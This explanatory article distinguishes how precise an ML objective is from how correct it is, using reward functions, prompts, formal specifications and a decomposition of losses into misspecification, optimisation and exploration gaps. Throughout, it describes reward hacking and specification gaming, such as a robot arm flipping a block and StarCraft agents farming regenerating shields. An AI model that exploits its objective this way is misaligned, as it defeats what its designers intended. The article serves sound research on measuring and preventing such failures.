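# Specification precision and specification correctness: judging claims that tighter objectives cost capability

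## Precision and correctness are different properties of an objective

In machine learning, a specification is whatever tells a system what to do: a reward function, a prompt, a schema (a template that the output has to fit), a rubric or a set of constraints. People easily confuse how detailed a specification is with how right it is, but a detailed specification can still be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from DeepMind, in which a simulated robot arm was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's underside at moments when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its underside to a block's height above the table and earned the reward without any stacking.

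The grasping reward measured height exactly, but at the wrong point. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) report in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* that the arm flipped the brick because the reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". While designing the reward, they also found a case where the arm never stacked the bricks, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

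Krakovna and colleagues suggest repairing the reward by adding requirements that the top face of the red block be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They call the original reward too broad, which seems right because it specified height exactly but left open which way up the block should be. In this case, making the specification more precise would also correct it.

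### The terms

The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. Precision is how much a specification rules out, whether or not it rules out the right things. Correctness is how well the specification matches the intended task in what it permits or prefers, and misspecification is a mismatch between the two.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a related distinction using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula given to the system, perhaps a penalty for slowness plus a bonus for keeping clear of other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Correctness is a matter of how well the design specification matches the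 ideal one. But experiments score the robot's behaviour, which also depends on how well it learned, so a bad score alone cannot show that the formula is wrong.

Measurement science has had the same trouble with its words. JCGM's *measurement accuracy*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, tells readers not to use "measurement precision" for accuracy. Chemists have a similar note in IUPAC's *precision*: the word concerns only the scatter of repeated results, and people sometimes misuse it for closeness to the true value. A kitchen scale that always reads 40 grams too heavy is precise in this sense. (The analogy is loose, since the precision of a specification is about what it excludes and not about scatter.)

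The robot arm learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the arm observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, and the number it receives after each action is the reward. Optimisation means adjusting the policy π to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

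J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't refer to the intended task, so the designer's wishes can affect it only through the rewards.

The learner also starts out not knowing what its actions will do. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that it has to learn its policy by exploring the environment. Exploring means trying different behaviours, and a learner gets no reward from a behaviour it never tries. A language model has done most of its learning before it reads a prompt, but its prompt can also be detailed or vague, and right or wrong.

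### Vague or precise, right or wrong

Suppose someone goes away for two weeks and leaves a neighbour in charge of a fern, which needs regular water, and a cactus, which needs none. The note "Look after the plants" is vague but correct. "Give everything plenty of water" is vague and incorrect, and following it would rot the cactus. "Half a litre for the fern on Mondays and Thursdays, nothing for the cactus" is precise and correct. If that note swapped the two plants, it would be just as precise, but it could well kill both. A neighbour who knows plants would do better with "Look after the plants" than with the swapped note, because the swapped note is incorrect, not because it is detailed.

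A small calculation illustrates the same point. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proposes that one way to define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. Suppose a robot can face ten situations, with two possible actions in each, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible behaviours. Suppose also that the designer would accept 64 of them, and that the robot picks at random among those its specification permits.

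| Specification | Behaviours permitted | Acceptable ones among them | Chance of an acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 64 | 6.25% |
| Vague, correct | 256 | 64 | 25% |
| Precise, correct | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Precise, wrong | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |

The last two specifications are equally precise because each rules out 992 of the 1,024 behaviours. Tightening the vague specification to 32 behaviours quadruples or halves the success rate, depending on which 32 remain. The wrong specification still does better than no specification, so a designer who checks only that it helps could easily keep it.

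The precise, correct specification forbids 32 good behaviours. If the designer is indifferent among the 64, the designer loses nothing. There is a loss only if the best behaviours are among the forbidden ones, in which case the robot always behaves acceptably but never does the best thing. Abel and colleagues allow for such cases with a second definition of a task, as a ranking of policies in which some can be great, some merely good and some bad. If the designer had such a ranking in mind, a specification that forbids the top of it is partly misspecified, and the loss is a failure of correctness.

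The random pick is a simplification, because a trained robot moves towards whatever scores highest. If the wrong specification comes with a reward that scores its four acceptable behaviours below the other 28, a perfect optimiser's chance of behaving acceptably is zero, not 12.5%.

### Four things "tight" can mean

"Tighter" can describe at least four changes to an objective, and one experiment may make several of them at once.

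The plainest way to tighten an objective is to add requirements to a prompt or terms to a reward. This increases precision as defined above. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt's specificity as the number of stated or implied constraints it contains. Each constraint that is not redundant shrinks the set of valid answers, so "writing an adventure story" is more specific than "writing a story".

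Making feedback more frequent is a different change. A warehouse robot has a sparse reward if it earns one only on reaching its destination, and a dense reward if it earns something at many points along the way. Popov and colleagues found that their robot arm learned nothing on the full task when rewarded only for stacked bricks, but solved it when they added intermediate rewards for reaching, grasping and getting closer. The sparse reward was still correct, since the arm learned the whole task from it alone when the experimenters started episodes at points along successful runs.

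The frequency and content of rewards tend to change together, because every extra reward has to be for something. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, whose designers gave a dense reward for damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields grow back, and the trained agents repeatedly let them recover and shot at them again when they could have killed the enemy units. A researcher who compared this reward with a sparse reward for winning would be changing both how often feedback comes and what it is for. Jothimurugan and colleagues object to reward engineering in general because it conflates specifying what the agent should accomplish with guiding the agent towards it.

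Stricter enforcement changes what happens when a system breaks a requirement, but leaves the requirement itself the same. For example, a prompt can ask a language model for a certain output format, or software can block any text that would violate the same format. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction for trained agents, between repairs that revise the reward and repairs that change the environment so that it enforces a constraint the designers had left implicit.

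Stronger optimisation pressure means pursuing the same specification harder, with a better algorithm or more training. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and land closer to the intended outcome. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives this a simple form. Write the reward for an output as

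r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the output truly is, s is some irrelevant feature that the reward happens to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well aligned the reward is. Selecting hard for high r favours outputs that are high in s as well as outputs that are high in q. The specification has not become any more detailed. The system is just better at finding its flaws.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that making a reward vaguer by leaving terms out usually does not prevent hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. They do find non-trivial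 unhackable pairs when the set of policies is finite.

### From a lower score to "precision costs capability"

The inference at issue is that precision reduces capability, since the tighter condition scored lower. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern under the heading "More Constraint Is Not Better". The study tried five prompts on nine models, with three attempts each, and scored the output by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. With worked examples in the prompt and the model's own earlier messages as history, the three lightest prompts scored 0.244, 0.243 and 0.243, a prompt with a strict set of rules scored 0.216, and the most heavily specified prompt scored 0.159, which is 35% below the lightest.

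This large drop is evidence against the idea that more guidance always helps, but it is less clear that precision caused it. The study attributes the drop to the last prompt narrowing things so far that the model becomes "unwilling to commit", which could just as easily result from what the prompt demands as from how much it demands. The strict rules also had mixed results. Without worked examples, and with the reference messages as history, they scored 0.220, higher than all three lighter prompts.

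*Universal Conditional Logic* (2026) states the inference in its strongest form, as an "Over-Specification Paradox". Prompt quality supposedly rises linearly with the level of specification S up to about 0.509, then falls quadratically. This is more a claim than a finding, and one of the preprint's examples fits it badly. The preprint cites a prompt at S = 0.40 that scored 0.02 out of 1 as evidence for one of the penalties of over-specification. But 0.40 is below the threshold at which more detail is supposed to reduce quality, and the preprint's own formula predicts a quality of about 0.79 there.

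Bhuiya and colleagues are more careful. They suggest that language models do worse as constraints are added because fewer answers remain valid. This may be a good explanation, since a smaller target is harder to hit, all else being equal. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) starts from an even milder hypothesis, that some tasks benefit from vague prompts while others need detailed ones.

The lower score does not establish the general claim that tighter objectives reduce capability. In the 1,024-behaviour example, the success rate fell from 25% to 12.5% because the added detail was wrong, and the same amount of correct detail would have raised it to 100%. A correct objective could also be harder to optimise, or it could lead a learner to try fewer things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that investigators need to trace any failure to the specification, the learning, the execution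 or some interaction of these before they blame the objective.

A lower score doesn't show that an added detail was wrong either, because correct details can also lower a score. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted single requirements from programming problems, among other changes to the wording, and sometimes got better code. One problem asked for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network, which is twice the total road length minus the longest path. The prompt correctly stated that each road's length was at most 10⁹, and one of its examples included a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store). The model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path and answered 14 instead of 11. It got the problem right without the limit on road length. Akli and colleagues think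 the limit and the warning together primed the model towards the wrong method. They inferred this from reading the code, so it is plausible but not proven.

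## Measuring precision and correctness separately

The easiest specifications to measure are those that permit some behaviours and forbid the rest. If there are N possible behaviours and the specification permits K of them, then

precision = log₂(N/K) bits

Each extra bit of precision halves the number of behaviours a specification permits. Correctness is measured by two error rates, the share of bad behaviours that the specification permits and the share of good behaviours that it forbids.

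For the robot with 1,024 behaviours, of which the designer would accept 64, the numbers are:

| Specification | Precision | Bad behaviours permitted | Good behaviours forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, correct | 2 bits | 192 of 960 (20%) | 0 of 64 (0%) |
| Precise, correct | 5 bits | 0 of 960 (0%) | 32 of 64 (50%) |
| Precise, wrong | 5 bits | 28 of 960 (2.9%) | 60 of 64 (94%) |

Each of the first two specifications has only one kind of error, while the wrong one has both. The wrong specification permits a smaller share of the bad behaviours than the vague one does, but only because it permits few behaviours of any kind, so one column isn't enough to judge a specification.

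Precision and correctness aren't completely independent. A specification makes no errors only if it permits exactly the 64 acceptable behaviours, which gives it a precision of log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits. A vaguer specification has to permit some bad behaviours, and a more precise one has to forbid some good ones. But correctness can still vary a lot at a given precision. At 5 bits, for example, the 32 permitted behaviours could all be good or all be bad.

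### Estimating the errors from samples

Nobody can list every behaviour of a real program, so researchers estimate the two error rates from samples. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to turn informal programming problems into formal specifications, which are logical conditions on a program's inputs and outputs. They illustrate both errors with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or answer −1 if the number isn't there. A specification that accepts any position of the number permits bad answers, since the position may not be the first, while one that leaves out the −1 case forbids good answers.

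The researchers tested each specification on cases with known answers, including inputs that programming contestants had written to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the 581 problems. Measured success fell steadily as the researchers made the tests more numerous and varied, so a small set of tests makes specifications look more correct than they are.

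*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 valid inputs for most of its smaller problems. If those inputs were a random sample, a specification that accepted all 50 could still forbid almost 6% of valid inputs, at 95% confidence. Language models wrote the inputs, so the sample wasn't random and the uncertainty is probably larger.

One specification can also be too strict in one part and too loose in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. A language model wrote a specification for it that rejected valid inputs such as "+" and put too weak a condition on the output. The repair had to loosen the input condition and tighten the output condition, so it would not have been good advice to make the whole specification more precise or less precise.

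Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it permits nothing bad and complete if it forbids nothing good. *Intent Formalization* (2026) swaps the two terms, so readers comparing these papers should check which definitions each one uses.

### How much of a reward's information is right

A reward function scores behaviours instead of permitting or forbidding them, so it needs different measures. Information theory offers two. The entropy of the stated reward, H(r̂), is roughly the average number of bits it takes to identify the reward that the designer wrote, out of all those the designer might have written. The mutual information between the stated reward r̂ and the true reward r* is the part of this that depends on what the designer wants:

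I(r*; r̂) = H(r̂) − H(r̂ | r*)

The last term is the entropy that remains in the stated reward for someone who already knows the true one.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to fetch one of eight boxes, each equally likely, and writes a reward that specifies a box and one of four routes. The designer doesn't care about the route and picks it at random. If the reward specifies the right box, its entropy is 3 + 2 = 5 bits and its mutual information with the true reward is 3 bits. If the designer picks the box at random as well, the entropy is still 5 bits but the mutual information is zero.

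A good reward needs enough mutual information, but a reward can have enough and still be incorrect. Suppose the designer always specifies the box after the one wanted, with box 1 following box 8. A robot that maximises this reward will fetch the wrong box every time, yet the mutual information is still 3 bits, because someone who knew of the designer's habit could work out the right box.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much a reward needs. In their model, the designer fixes the reward in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy that maximises the reward. If the expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, then

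I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here V̄ is the expected true reward from perfectly optimising the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which grows as the threshold rises further above what an uninformed reward would achieve. Finally, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome.

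The factor of 1/p appears because any single safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the reward has to identify something like 1/p of them to give the agent alternatives. If the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed figure V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a thousand, then D is about 2.33 bits and the reward needs at least 2,300 bits of information about the designer's wishes.

The bound assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes, that the designer's wishes are independent of what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. The last assumption is hard to accept, because it implies that an agent can't use what it learns about how bad one house fire is to predict how bad another would be.

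Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p could stay tiny because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. The bound depends heavily on this claim. If each group instead contained 10,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a thousand, the agent could almost always reach some member of any group, and the bound in the example would fall from 2,300 bits to about 2.3. It is therefore far from clear that real rewards need enormous amounts of detail. The theorem shows more convincingly that detail counts towards the requirement only if it is informative about the true reward.

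### Coarse rewards that are safe to optimise

A reward can also be imprecise because it gives equal scores to behaviours that the designer would rank. Skalse and colleagues, in their paper on reward hacking, work out when this is safe. In symbols, a pair of rewards is hackable if the two rank some policies π and π′ in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A simplification is a reward that turns at least one of the true reward's strict preferences into a tie, keeps its existing ties, and never reverses a preference.

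Suppose that a robot has three available policies:

| Policy | True reward | Coarse reward favouring A | Coarse reward favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards are equally coarse, since each has only two levels. The one favouring A is a simplification, and any change of policy that raises it also raises the true reward. The one favouring B is hackable, because switching from A to B raises the score but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2. Even a simplification doesn't guarantee the best result, because a robot might choose B if a coarse reward gave both A and B a score of 1.

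The simplification becomes hackable if the robot can randomise, for example by following A a quarter of the time and C otherwise. This mixture has a true reward of 1.5, which is worse than B's 2, but under the coarse reward favouring A it scores 0.25 and B scores 0. Because of mixtures like this, once a robot can randomise freely, the only useful unhackable rewards are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

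They also give an example of a cleaning robot that earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is coarse but unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomise. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same reward is hackable, since it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone. The stated reward is equally precise in both cases, and only what the designer wants has changed.

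Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small or unlikely the reversal is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than some reference policy. The looser definition seems more useful for experiments, which usually test whether optimising the proxy did harm overall.

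### Distances between rewards

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, but some errors are worse than others. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A tiny reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

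Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a measure called EPIC, which has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, which is extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a score and the agent moves from state s to state s′. Shaping of this kind can guide a learner along the way, but it never changes which policies are best. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and converts it into a distance:

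distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. If the three policies above are the three possible actions in a one-step task, weighted equally, the coarse reward favouring A is 0.26 from the true reward and the one favouring B is 0.71 from it. These distances show the difference in correctness between two equally coarse rewards.

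EPIC doesn't involve training a policy, so nobody can mistake failed training for a wrong reward. A trained policy can also do well when the reward is wrong. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will still choose A. The mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent picks C over B. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by perfectly optimising the wrong reward, provided the sample covers the transitions the agent will make.

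However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on sampled transitions unlike those in their training data, and that the rewards are inaccurate on such transitions.

STARC, the later measure, accounts for how the environment behaves, and its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the true reward lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But in a simulated reaching task, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero. The estimates still put the candidate rewards in the expected order, so they are better for ranking rewards than for judging one reward alone.

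### Comparing behaviour with the user's expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define misspecification without referring to a true reward. Each of the user's expectations sets a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, "Never enter the unsafe room" sets the limit at zero. The user picks a reward that would meet all the expectations in the environment as the user imagines it. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the actual environment breaks any expectation.

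In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches and rewards the wrong one. No reward could both lead the robot to safety and seem right to the supervisor. The same reward would have been correct if the switches had been reversed, so correctness depends on the environment as well as the reward.

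The definition only classifies a specification as correct or incorrect, but counting broken expectations measures how incorrect it is. Mechergui and Sreedharan counted them in grid worlds where the user's picture of the layout was slightly wrong. A simplified version of an earlier method, inverse reward design, broke about one to six expectations per problem on average. Their own method asks the user whether particular states matter and guarantees that any policy it selects breaks none. It needed 1.4 to 14 questions on average. These results are probably optimistic for real users, since the experiment took every answer from the correct list of expectations.

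### Where the measures break down

The biggest obstacle is that the intended task is often unwritten. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can rarely compare a reward with the true one outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and giving more credence to larger clusters of similar rewards, but methods that learn from the same flawed data could easily agree on the same mistake. Users can't list all their expectations either. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may leave out whatever they believe to be impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, a language model acting as judge was no substitute for careful tests, missing 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught.

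Measures of precision have a different problem, because counts of behaviours depend on how detailed the description is. Suppose a 5-bit specification permits 32 of 1,024 behaviours, and a more detailed description distinguishes eight versions of each permitted behaviour but leaves the other 992 as they were. The specification now permits 256 of 1,248 behaviours, so its precision has dropped to 2.3 bits even though the robot has not changed.

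One remedy is to weight behaviours by how often a system produces them anyway. For a language model, an experimenter could sample answers without a requirement and check what share of them satisfy it. If one answer in 32 does, the requirement adds 5 bits for that model. The figure could differ for another model, so it is only meaningful if the model is named.

Prompt length is a much worse measure, because irrelevant text makes a prompt longer without making it more precise. A longer prompt can even be less precise. Suppose a model has to reply with a whole number from 1 to 100. "Pick a prime below 10" leaves four answers, or 4.6 bits of precision. "Pick a number that is greater than zero, smaller than ten and only one digit long" is three times as long but leaves nine answers, or 3.5 bits. Counting constraints, as Bhuiya and colleagues do, at least ignores padding, but it counts a constraint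 that excludes almost everything the same as one that excludes almost nothing.

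## Splitting a measured loss into its causes

Measures of precision and correctness describe a specification on its own, but most studies report how well a system did after training on it, and that depends on the learner too. To separate the effects of a wrong objective, poor optimisation and too little exploration, let T(π) be the true performance of a policy π, meaning its score on the intended task, and consider four policies:

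- π* has the highest true performance of all policies.
- π_S scores highest on the specification S, whatever its true performance.
- π_X is the policy the learner reaches under S when the experimenters supply the experience it needs.
- π_L is the policy the learner reaches under S when it has to explore for itself.

The shortfall from the best possible true performance is T(π*) − T(π_L), which is the sum of three gaps:

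misspecification gap = T(π*) − T(π_S)

optimisation gap = T(π_S) − T(π_X)

exploration gap = T(π_X) − T(π_L)

The sum is exact because T(π_S) and T(π_X) cancel. Every gap is a difference in true performance, even though the learner trains only on S.

### A more correct objective with a lower score

Imagine a robot that loads a dishwasher. Its true performance is the number of plates out of 100 that come out clean and unbroken. One team rewards the robot for every plate it puts in the machine. A perfect optimiser of this vague reward would cram the plates together, and only 80 would come out clean. Another team rewards it only for plates that stand in their own slots and face the sprayer. This precise reward doesn't suit a few oddly shaped plates, but a perfect optimiser of it would still get 95 clean. The full results are:

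| | Vague reward | Precise reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misspecification gap | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Optimisation gap | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Exploration gap | 5 | 25 | +20 |
| Final score | 70 | 55 | −15 |

The precise reward is the more correct of the two, and its misspecification gap is 15 points smaller. The final score is still 15 points lower because the other two gaps grew by 10 and 20 points (−15 + 10 + 20 = 15). A robot that moves its arm more or less at random will seldom stand a plate in a slot, so it seldom earns the precise reward and has little to learn from. A study that reports only the final scores will attribute a 15-point loss to precision without showing that the misspecification gap shrank.

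The ranking also depends on how much help the robots get. If both teams supplied the experience their robots needed, the precise reward would score 80 and the other 75. If optimisation were also perfect, the scores would be 95 and 80.

### The older split of learning error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of systems that learn to predict from examples, such as spam filters. They also compare four things. The best possible predictor is f*, and the best one within the family F that the system can represent is f*_F. The predictor with the lowest error on the n training examples is f_n, and f̃_n is the one that the algorithm returns, perhaps after stopping early. If E(f) is the expected error of f on new data, then

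excess error = [E(f*_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

averaged over possible training sets. The terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

The estimation error resembles the exploration gap, since both come from limited data. But a robot's behaviour affects what data it gets, unlike a spam filter's. Bottou and Bousquet's split has no misspecification gap, because it uses the same measure of error for training and testing. The three-gap split has no separate term for approximation error, so if a network is too small to represent π_S, the resulting loss counts towards the optimisation gap.

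Bottou and Bousquet also show that the size of each term depends on which resource runs out. If examples are scarce but computing time isn't, the algorithm can run until the optimisation error is negligible. If time is scarce, the best predictors come from stochastic methods, which adjust after every example. These are the worst optimisers of those compared, but they get through more examples in the time available. The dishwasher figures would likewise mean little unless we knew how long each robot trained.

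The equation itself doesn't imply a trade-off. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) notes that the trade-off between approximation and estimation error is not a universal fact that follows from the split, although people often present it as one. In the dishwasher example, one gap shrank while the others grew, but the arithmetic didn't require this. A different precise reward, perhaps with some credit for bringing a plate near a slot, might have shrunk all three.

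### Order, negative gaps and ties

The policy π_X combines the learner's actual optimiser with ideal experience. It would be just as reasonable to combine ideal optimisation with the learner's actual experience, which gives the best policy that anyone could work out from what the robot tried. Say that this policy would score 60 under the precise reward:

| Precise reward | Robot's own experience | Supplied experience |
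|---|---|---|
| Actual optimiser | 55 | 80 |
| Perfect optimiser | 60 | 95 |

Going from 95 to 55 by way of 80 gives an optimisation gap of 15 and an exploration gap of 25. Going by way of 60 gives an optimisation gap of 5 and an exploration gap of 35. Both orders are valid, and the splits differ because the optimiser matters more when there is good experience to learn from. Researchers should report which order they used, and should report both splits if they can measure all four scores.

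Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, use the second order. They sent language models through mazes and grids of rooms to find balls worth different amounts, then computed the best route using only what each model had found. The exploration gap is the best achievable return minus that route's return, and the exploitation gap is that route's return minus what the model collected.

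In a small example from Grams and colleagues, an agent starts with an exploration gap of 6 and no exploitation gap. It then gives up some reward to explore, which reduces the exploration gap to 3 but creates an exploitation gap of 9. The total loss doubles from 6 to 12 although the agent now knows more, so someone looking only at the return would think its exploration had got worse. The method requires computing the best use of the agent's experience, which they acknowledge is intractable in many environments.

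Gaps can also be negative, because optimising a wrong objective less thoroughly sometimes helps. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave each of several small simulated environments a true reward and a series of increasingly different proxy rewards, then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They found the policies by value iteration, which calculates how good each action is from a complete description of the environment, so failed training and poor exploration can't explain the drop. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a simple example of the same problem, where optimising a reward that had looked predictive during training makes acceptable outputs rarer.

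Suppose a perfect optimiser of a vague reward scores 60 out of a possible 100, but a half-trained robot scores 70. The misspecification gap is 40, and the other two gaps add up to −10. Giving this robot a better optimiser could easily lower its score. The total shortfall can therefore be small even when the objective is very wrong, so the gaps are worth reporting separately even when the total looks fine.

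A reward can also contain errors without having a misspecification gap, as long as its best policy is right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that such errors can speed up learning. In their experiments, the true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. A wrong reward differs only in giving the mediocre output −1. Both rewards have the same optimum, so the wrong one has no misspecification gap.

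The difference appears during training. Policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, pushes each output up or down in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward first shifts probability to the mediocre output. The push toward the best output then becomes tiny, and progress stalls. Training on the wrong reward avoids this stall by shifting probability directly to the best output. If the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer.

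The proof covers a simple type of policy trained with exact gradients, so every update takes every output into account. The delay therefore doesn't come from failing to sample the best output, and under any fixed training budget it is part of the optimisation gap. An experimenter who trained on both rewards and compared the final scores might conclude that the true reward was the misspecified one.

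Optimisation and exploration are harder to tell apart with ordinary sampling. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that an optimiser may settle on a poor policy if it samples too narrow a range of situations and actions. It also argues that the shape of the optimisation problem can be difficult in itself, so noisy gradients aren't necessarily the main obstacle.

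Finally, several policies may tie for the highest score on a specification, as is common with vague ones. "Look after the plants" allows many watering routines, so the experimenter has to decide whether T(π_S) is the average over the tied policies or the worst of them. That choice can change which objective looks more correct. A learner with good habits may also do better than the average of the tied policies, which is another way to get a negative gap.

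### Controls for each gap

Experimenters should score both the vague and the precise arms of a study on the intended task. If they score each robot on its own reward, the robot that crams plates into the machine will look excellent. But intended-task scores alone can't distinguish a faulty reward from a faulty optimiser, as Gleave and colleagues and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* both point out.

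Measuring the misspecification gap requires knowing what a perfect optimiser of each objective would do. In a small environment, value iteration can compute this. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) applies a similar idea to faulty simulators and measures the loss they cause before any optimisation takes place. For a prompt, a careful person could follow the instructions exactly, and someone could then grade the result on the intended task.

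In a large environment the exact optimum is usually out of reach, but Gleave and colleagues give an upper bound:

misspecification gap ≤ 16K‖R‖d / (1 − γ)

Here R is the true reward, ‖R‖ is its overall size, d is the EPIC distance between the true and stated rewards, and γ is the discount factor. K is at least 1 and grows if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample used to compute d.

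The bound is loose. If every true reward is plus or minus 1 and γ is 0.9, total returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. Even with K = 1, the bound is 160d, which is informative only if the distance d is below 0.125. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on STARC, add that the bound limits absolute loss, but that loss relative to the reward at stake is what matters. If every available policy earns between 9.0 and 9.1, a loss of 0.1 is the largest possible.

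A large distance also doesn't prove that the gap is large. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies earn the same there, so the gap is zero however wrong the reward is. In large environments, the most practical approach is probably to run several strong algorithms for a long time on each objective, pick the policy that scores highest on that objective, and score it on the intended task. The chosen policy approximates π_S, but the approximation can be poor if all the algorithms fail in the same way.

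To measure the optimisation gap, experimenters need to tune the vague and precise objectives separately. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, can make each training update ten times as large and ruin the result. If experimenters choose their settings on the vague objective and reuse them for the precise one, the loss they measure may come from badly chosen settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists unfair comparisons among the common failures of reinforcement learning projects, alongside failures of reward, optimisation and exploration. A fair comparison gives both objectives the same number of tuning trials, the same amount of training and several random seeds. If a stronger optimiser then closes most of the difference without any new experience, the difference was an optimisation gap.

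To identify the exploration gap, experimenters can supply demonstrations or start episodes from varied states, as Popov and colleagues did with their robot arm. Demonstrations, however, also contain information about the intended task, so a robot that simply copies a skilled person will load the dishwasher well under either reward, or under no reward at all. Varied starting states isolate the exploration gap better because they bring the robot near the reward without showing it what to do there.

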